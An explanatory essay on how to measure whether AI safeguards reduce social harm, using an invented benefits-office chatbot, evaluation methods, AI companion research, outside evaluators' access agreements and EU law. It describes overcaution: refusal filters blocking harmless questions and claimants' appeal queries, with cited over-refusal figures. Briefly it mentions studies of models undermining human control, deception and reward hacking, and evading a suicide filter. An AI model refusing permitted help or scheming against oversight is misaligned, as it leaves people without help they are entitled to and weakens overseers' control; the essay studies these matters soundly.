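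Suppose a city benefits office puts a chatbot on its website in January. A refusal filter stops the chatbot from replying when a question looks like a request for legal advice or help with fraud. By June, complaints have fallen from 400 a month to 240, and the office credits the chatbot. Clear answers may have helped claimants send the correct documents, so that caseworkers made fewer mistakes and people had less to complain about. But the filter may also have refused people who asked how to challenge a decision, and they may have given up. The office may also have received fewer claims, or people may now take their complaints to a local charity.

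Filters can refuse harmless questions. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that adding a filter to a chatbot cut the share of harmful test prompts it answered from 73.2 to 2.4 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. The harmless test prompts were designed to resemble dangerous requests, so the refusal rate among ordinary claimants would probably be lower. Still, a filter may block a woman's question about how to claim without her husband finding out because it resembles a question about fraud.

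In a 1997 textbook, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the tests used in process tracing. The table applies them to the explanation that claimants gave up because of the filter.

| Test | If investigators find the evidence | If they don't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely | Complaints began to fall in the month the chatbot arrived |
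| Hoop | It survives | It is ruled out | The logs contain refusals of questions about challenging a decision |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It is weaker but survives | A claimant asked how to appeal, met a refusal and let the deadline pass for that reason |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are ruled out | It is ruled out | A full follow-up of people with valid grievances traces the whole fall to refusals |

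The smoking gun in this example confirms the explanation for only one claimant. Showing that refusals account for all 160 missing complaints would require finding out how many other claimants had the same experience. Doubly decisive evidence would establish the cause of all 160, but it is rarely available in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Investigators usually have to combine several weaker tests.

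Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, adds that a test's value depends on how hard it is to pass. Almost any filter will refuse a few questions about appeals, so finding a few such refusals in the logs is weak evidence. Finding that the filter refused most of these questions would be much stronger evidence. Failing a smoking-gun test can also be informative if the evidence should have been easy to find. If investigators interviewed 50 people who had met such a refusal and all 50 had appealed anyway, few people could have given up because of a refusal.

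Complaints are weak evidence of how well an office treats people, because their number depends on how readily people complain as well as on how often the office wrongs them. Mahoney describes a dispute about a similar problem in the Indian state of Kerala, where some researchers inferred from people's own reports that illness was common. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen objected that such reports also depend on how people perceive illness and talk about it.

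### Better answers or people giving up?

A change in the British benefits system raised the same question. Since 2013, most claimants who disagree with a decision have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at it again before they can appeal to a tribunal, as CPAG's *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* (2024) explains. *Decision making and mandatory reconsideration*, from the government's social security advisory committee (SSAC), found that appeals fell after the change, but not for benefits exempt from it. That comparison, a simple form of difference-in-differences, suggests that the extra step caused the fall. It doesn't show whether appeals fell because the department corrected its mistakes sooner or because the extra step led claimants to give up.

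SSAC thought deterrence might explain some of the fall. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, was concerned in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that people with good cases were dropping out. According to JUSTICE, claimants who had lost twice often saw no point in going on, despite high success rates at the tribunal, and the process was hardest for people with mental health conditions or learning disabilities. The official error figures that SSAC examined could not settle the question because they left out people wrongly denied a benefit.

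The invented office could fill that gap by checking refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims a month. Before the chatbot, 200 of these refusals are wrong, 100 people appeal and 60 of them win. That leaves 140 wrong decisions among the 900 that nobody appealed, or 16 per cent. Once the chatbot is in use, only 60 people appeal.

| What happened | Wrong refusals | Appeals won | Wrong refusals among the 940 unchallenged |
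|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers led to better decisions | 100 | 30 of 60 | 70 (7 per cent) |
| People gave up | 200 | 36 of 60 | 164 (17 per cent) |

An independent reviewer who re-examined a random sample of 200 unchallenged refusals would expect to find about 15 mistakes if decisions had improved and about 35 if people had given up appealing. The success rate of appeals is a less reliable guide because it depends on who appeals. If clearer explanations persuaded people with hopeless cases not to appeal, the success rate would rise even though the office's decisions were no better or worse.

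The review would show that people were losing money they were owed, but not that the filter was responsible. With the consent of people whose claims were wrongly refused, investigators would next read their chat logs and interview them. They should recruit from the list of refused claims, because a sample of complainants would exclude everyone who had given up without complaining.

The numbers of appeals and reversed decisions also measure claimants' power to object. Investigators should report both per 1,000 refusals. They should also report how long reversals take, because a family without money for food may not be able to wait four months.

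Investigators need to measure staff discretion separately. They could count how often caseworkers depart from the chatbot's advice, check whether caseworkers can lift a refusal themselves, and find out who may change the filter's rules. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots were accurate, so caseworkers need to be able to disregard a wrong answer. If caseworkers depart from the advice less often over time, the chatbot may have improved, or they may fear blame for contradicting it. Watching them handle cases and interviewing them without a manager present would help to tell these explanations apart.

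### Which mechanism works for whom

Even if the office learned that some people had given up, it would still need to know which people and why. Realist evaluation, which Pawson and Tilley introduced in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*, is designed to answer that question. They define a mechanism as the way people interpret and respond to what a programme offers. A school breakfast club, for example, might improve attention by feeding hungry children, or by letting children finish gossiping before lessons start. The context determines which mechanisms operate, and different mechanisms produce different outcomes.

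Pawson and Tilley contrast adding fluoride to water, which works on anyone who drinks it, with advice on brushing teeth, which people may ignore. A refusal filter is like fluoride in that it blocks an answer whatever the user thinks of it, but like the advice in that its effect on the user's life depends on what they do next. Evaluators of the benefits chatbot could therefore write down predictions such as these before collecting data.

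| Context | Mechanism | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant has an adviser to ring | A refusal prompts them to ask the adviser | Appeals hardly change |
| The claimant has no adviser and a deadline is close | They take the refusal as the office's final answer | Appeals fall |
| The claimant has a simple question about documents | A clear answer prevents a mistake | Complaints fall because decisions improve |

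Evaluators could then compare claimants with and without advisers. If appeals fell equally in both groups, the evaluators would have to revise their theory that having an adviser protects claimants.

The British government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation shows why people who copy a programme need to know how it worked. A researcher tested whether marking household property, with heavy local publicity, reduced burglary in three fairly isolated villages. Burglaries fell, and the evidence favoured deterrence over the three other mechanisms she tested, such as making stolen goods harder to sell. She suggested that the window stickers announcing the scheme might have deterred burglars more than the marks did. If so, a town that copied only the marks might see no benefit.

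The guide advises against the method when decision-makers only want an average effect or when there is no outcome data. The method is also so flexible that evaluators who compare enough groups will find some combination of context and mechanism that fits the results by chance, so they should write down their predictions first. Even then, TASO's *Realist evaluation briefing* says the method can offer plausible explanations at best.

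Pawson and Tilley rejected experiments as a way to evaluate social programmes. Bonell et al. agree that evaluators should study context and mechanisms, but argue for combining this with experiments. The benefits office could do so by adding a "speak to a person" button to a random half of its refusals. If claimants without advisers appealed more often when they had the button, that would support the theory that they had been taking refusals as final. Interviews could check whether they had.

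### Reddit posts and interviews about AI companions

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined a large statistical comparison with interviews. They identified Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika community as the start of their engagement with the app. They compared how 1,984 of these users wrote in the year before and the year after that date. The three comparison groups were people with similar earlier posts who discussed general chatbots, voice assistants or neither.

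The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by about half a percentage point more among the Replika users than in each comparison group. For suicidal thoughts, the difference was 0.6 to 1.4 points. The Replika users' language also became more focused on other people, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a possible benefit.

The researchers then interviewed 18 users of AI companions. Many described comfort, and one had rehearsed a difficult conversation with a friend. Another said Replika was enough and she no longer saw the need for a social circle. One man's chatbot had told him to seek out other people, but he recalled that "there was no one with me".

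The interviews and the Reddit data make up for each other's weaknesses. The Reddit data can't show why people wrote more about loneliness, but the interviews suggest that a companion that is always available can make meeting friends seem like too much effort. People who value a companion may not notice that they are becoming lonelier, but comparing their posts over two years can reveal it.

But the two methods could agree and both be misleading. A person may begin posting about Replika months after first using it, or because their life has just got worse. Matching people on their earlier posts can't remove the effect of a crisis that began that week. Yuan and colleagues collected each person's whole Reddit history, and members of Replika communities often discuss loneliness, so part of the rise may reflect where people were posting. The interviewees were a separate group, and several used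 other apps. All were still using a companion, so nobody could describe leaving one because it had made them worse or because they no longer needed it. Interviewing some of the Reddit users about what was happening when they first posted about Replika would be a stricter check.

### Following an effect along the chain

An interview may reveal that a claimant was harmed but not who could have prevented it. The benefits office might rent its chatbot from a software company that adapts another firm's model, with a filter from a third supplier. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" to describe how effects build up across such components and organisations.

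In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party classifier labels this a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a suitable reply. The employer then receives a formal report about an employee who was briefly under stress.

Auditors who examined only the language model would find nothing wrong, because its reply suited the crisis described in its input. Auditors who tested the finished product might detect the unnecessary report but not its cause. To find the cause, they would need a record of what each component received and passed on during the same conversation. Neumann and Singh point out that usually nobody can see the whole chain of components, and that publishing the model's weights doesn't help if the surrounding software stays hidden.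 They propose research on such audits but do not carry one out.

Auditors of the benefits chatbot could start from one missed appeal and work backwards. They might find that the filter's supplier had tuned it to catch fraud, that the software company had added a rule against legal advice to avoid being sued, and that the office had removed its phone number from the refusal message to save staff time. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they left the claimant without help. The auditors could then replay the conversation with one decision reversed at a time, to see which change would have given the claimant a way to appeal.

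The cause of a harm may also be how people use a working safeguard. Oduro and Kneese cite official investigations of two crashes involving self-driving cars. Both cars had appropriate safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. Auditors who read only software logs could miss why the operators acted this way, which is a reason to interview them too.

### Whether findings from a few cases generalise

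Critics object that 18 interviews, or a year in one benefits office, can't represent millions of people. They are right that such studies can't show how common an experience is. If 6 of 18 interviewees say they have withdrawn from friends, it doesn't follow that a third of all users have. Yuan and colleagues found that their last three interviews added no new themes. This suggests that they had heard the main experiences of people like their interviewees, but it doesn't show how common each one is.

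A few cases can still establish that something happens. One well-documented case of a claimant missing an appeal because of a refusal disproves an office's assurance that its filter can't have that effect. In *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, Blatter uses the term "possibilistic generalization" for the conclusions that process tracing supports beyond the cases studied. For example, a manager at another office learns from the claimant's case that a refusal can cause a missed appeal, and what traces to look for.

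An explanation can also apply to a new setting when percentages measured elsewhere do not. Pawson and Tilley argue that evaluators should carry a tested theory from one programme to the next, even when the programmes have different aims. For example, the theory that people without an adviser take a chatbot's refusal as final could apply to a hospital's appointment system or a university's admissions office. It might fail in either, so investigators should look for places where fewer people would give up if the theory were right, such as an office that prints a telephone number on every refusal. If people give up there just as often, the theory is wrong or incomplete.

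Randomised trials have limited external validity too. Anyone applying a finding from either method elsewhere needs a reason to think the same mechanism will operate there. Once fieldwork has identified a likely mechanism, researchers can use a survey to estimate how many people it affects. For the benefits office, they could ask a random sample of refused claimants whether they wanted to appeal and what stopped them.

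## Who can run these studies

To survey a random sample of refused claimants, researchers need a list of everyone the benefits office refused, and only the office has one. Other methods have similar requirements. Outsiders can often find a safeguard's failures without help, but they usually need the provider's co-operation to measure how much difference the safeguard makes.

### What each method needs

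A paired test needs the same model with and without the safeguard. The provider can keep both versions, but the public usually gets only the one with the safeguard. If the weights are open, outsiders can make the second version themselves. Open weights let Kirk and colleagues adjust a chatbot's warmth, for example, but outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT because its weights are closed.

To estimate how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, researchers need usage logs, which record what people asked and what they received. Outsiders can collect donated conversations, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, but people who donate their chats may differ from those who don't. A provider's records also show when the provider switched on each filter, a date that outsiders studying Grok could not determine exactly.

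Only the provider, or a deployer with its own product, can decide which users get a new classifier, and a randomised trial needs that control. Outsiders have more freedom with optional safeguards. For example, they could recruit volunteers and ask a random half to switch on a break reminder.

Finally, even a willing provider needs outside help to measure harm to its users. It can send them a survey, but it doesn't know who went to hospital or stopped seeing friends. Hospitals, schools and the users themselves have that information.

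Some providers now host embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

| Study | Outsider | Embedded evaluator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or red-team test of a public product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One model with and without a safeguard | Only if the weights are open | If given both versions | Yes |
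| Failure rate in real conversations | Only in donated conversations | If given the logs | Yes |
| Randomised trial of a safeguard | Only if users can switch it on themselves | Can design and check it | Yes |
| Effects on users' health or friendships | Yes, with consent | Only with contact with users | Only with help from users or hospitals |
| Displacement to other sites | Yes, where activity is public | Not from one company's data | Not from its own data |

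### What providers and outsiders have reported

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and third parties publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by third parties. It scores each on seven dimensions, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results.

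| Dimension | Example of what a report might cover | Companies' average at release |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | How often the model produces abuse | 0.95 |
| Bias and representational harm | Stereotypes in its answers | 0.74 |
| Performance disparity | Whether it works worse in some languages | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | Energy used in training | 0.57 |
| Financial costs | Computing resources used in training | 0.51 |
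| Privacy | Whether it reveals personal data | 0.29 |
| Data and moderation labour | Who labels the data, and for what pay | 0.12 |

Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed each report was, not whether its methods were sound. Across all dimensions, developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. A release report that ignored privacy scored 0 on privacy, but the researchers found third-party evaluations by searching for each subject, so those evaluations would rarely score 0. The figures are therefore better evidence that developers leave subjects out than that third parties do better work.

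Reporting has also declined, most clearly on environmental impact, where the average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta got full marks on bias for its first two Llama models but only 1 for Llama 4, though it still reported Llama 4's environmental impact in detail. The average score for bias recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, so the decline may not be permanent.

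The researchers also interviewed a few developers anonymously. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, since anyone can test a public model for stereotypes, but they can't learn from its answers how many people labelled its training data or what those workers earned. Only about 12 per cent of developers' reports mentioned this labour, and outside studies hardly covered it either.

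Even a perfect score would not show that anyone had measured social harm, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality.

Earlier reviews had linked gaps in the evidence to a lack of access. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the Google DeepMind survey of safety evaluations to more than 200, published between 2018 and December 2023. Only four tested audio and none tested video. Of the 95 evaluations of toxicity and the portrayal of social groups, 23 per cent measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders. Evaluators studied models' outputs much more than training data, classifiers or filters. Rauh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because companies keep those components private but let outsiders test the model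 itself through a developer interface. The most readily available evidence about a safeguard has therefore come from the model's outputs, where the safeguard's effect is hardest to separate from other influences.

In the same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?*. It concluded that evaluations are useful but can't show on their own that a model is safe in practice, and that outside evaluators often lacked the access they needed.

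### The access agreements of autumn 2026

Access has since widened for a few organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

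These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it especially important for readers to see it.

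On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

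Transluce has published detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

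OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes how to bypass a suicide filter, but less reasonable if it finds that a filter had no effect on users, because that finding gives an attacker little to exploit.

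Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of reports, but it could also suppress the kind of evidence about Instagram's rejected safeguards that came out through leaked documents and court testimony. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers may not learn what it was.

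In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. Internal messages could show researchers studying safeguards why managers rejected a change or switched off a filter, which logs of users' conversations would not explain.

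None of these projects aims to measure social harm. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and Mowshowitz quotes the company as focusing on models "during training and internal use". The review of tests for manipulation comes closest, but it assesses how well those tests detect manipulative behaviour, not what happens to the people a model manipulates. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns severe risks from advanced AI.

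This emphasis is reasonable because outsiders can't examine a model that a company hasn't released, and a failure to control one could be catastrophic. But the agreements weaken the claim that sensitive material can never leave a company's research team. If Apollo can examine training records, a public health researcher could examine records of crisis conversations under similar supervision.

### What the law requires

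The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to show that safeguards reduce social harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's mental well-being. They must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and independent auditors check compliance every year.

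The Act doesn't specify how a company should prove that a measure is effective. A company might count removed posts, but that is as weak a proxy for harm as a refusal rate. Article 40 partly remedies this by letting approved researchers apply, through a national regulator, for data that a platform keeps private. They can use these data to study systemic risks and the "adequacy, efficiency and impacts" of the platform's measures. The procedure has been available since October 2025.

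This gives outsiders a legal way to get the data for an interrupted time series or a difference-in-differences study, but it doesn't let them make a company withhold a safeguard from a random half of its users. It also doesn't cover every chatbot, because the Act's duties depend on the service. Outsiders could request data on Grok's activity on X, because X is a designated platform, but not data from a separate companion app with two million users.

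The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to models instead of platforms. Providers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, providers of the most powerful models commit to making their safeguards robust against deliberate attacks and, in most cases, to using independent external evaluators. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society, but how seriously emotional dependence is studied depends largely on whether the provider identifies it as a systemic risk.

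Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, so auditors in Illinois may have little reason to check whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier. Laws aimed at model developers therefore concentrate on other dangers, and the law that covers social harms most broadly applies to only some chatbots.

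### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Privacy is the best reason to limit access. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and deleting names doesn't make a conversation anonymous if it describes a rare illness and a divorce in a small town. Researchers who need to read conversations should ask users for consent or work on the provider's premises, on machines that don't let them copy the text.

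Many questions can be answered with aggregate figures. OpenAI has not published the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT for Teens gave a hotline, but it could do so without revealing anything about a particular teenager. An embedded evaluator could check the company's definition of a crisis against a sample of conversations before the company released the figure.

Sharing data also gives attackers more places to steal it from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and has since invested more in security. It already sorted information into six levels of confidentiality and limited the most sensitive to the researchers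 directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). Such precautions matter greatly for unreleased models, but less for data such as a table of hotline referrals, which would be of little use to a thief.

Companies also have trade secrets. Anthropic says it can't publicly share details of its computing and training. Researchers studying whether a break reminder helps people sleep need neither. They need to know who received the reminder and how long people used the product. That information would interest a competitor, but the company could let them publish the effect as a percentage. A company may still fear embarrassing results, which is a reason for outsiders to do the study.

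OpenAI itself supports independent testing, and in an account of its external testing it describes third-party assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside experts' judgement is not enough either, and that the evidence itself should be public. Her reasons are that researchers studying loss of control over AI have no settled methods, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. Both are also true of social harms. If an evaluator reports only that a safeguard "appears effective", nobody else can check the analysis for mistakes.

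Independence doesn't remove bias, since a campaign group may want an alarming result as much as a company wants a reassuring one. Preregistration restrains both. Before seeing any results, investigators publicly record the outcome they will measure, the number of people they will study and the analysis they will run. Without it, a company could test a useless safeguard on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one would look significant is

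1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64,

and the company could publish that one. A public register also reveals trials that a company started but never reported.

A good trial of a crisis safeguard could divide the work among three parties. The provider would assign users at random, a university would survey consenting users about whether they got help, and an embedded evaluator would check that the provider had followed the plan. All three would have to agree on the terms of publication before the trial began, because afterwards the provider would know whether the result was one it wanted to hide. The provider could reserve the right to redact a working method of evading the filter, but not the main result.
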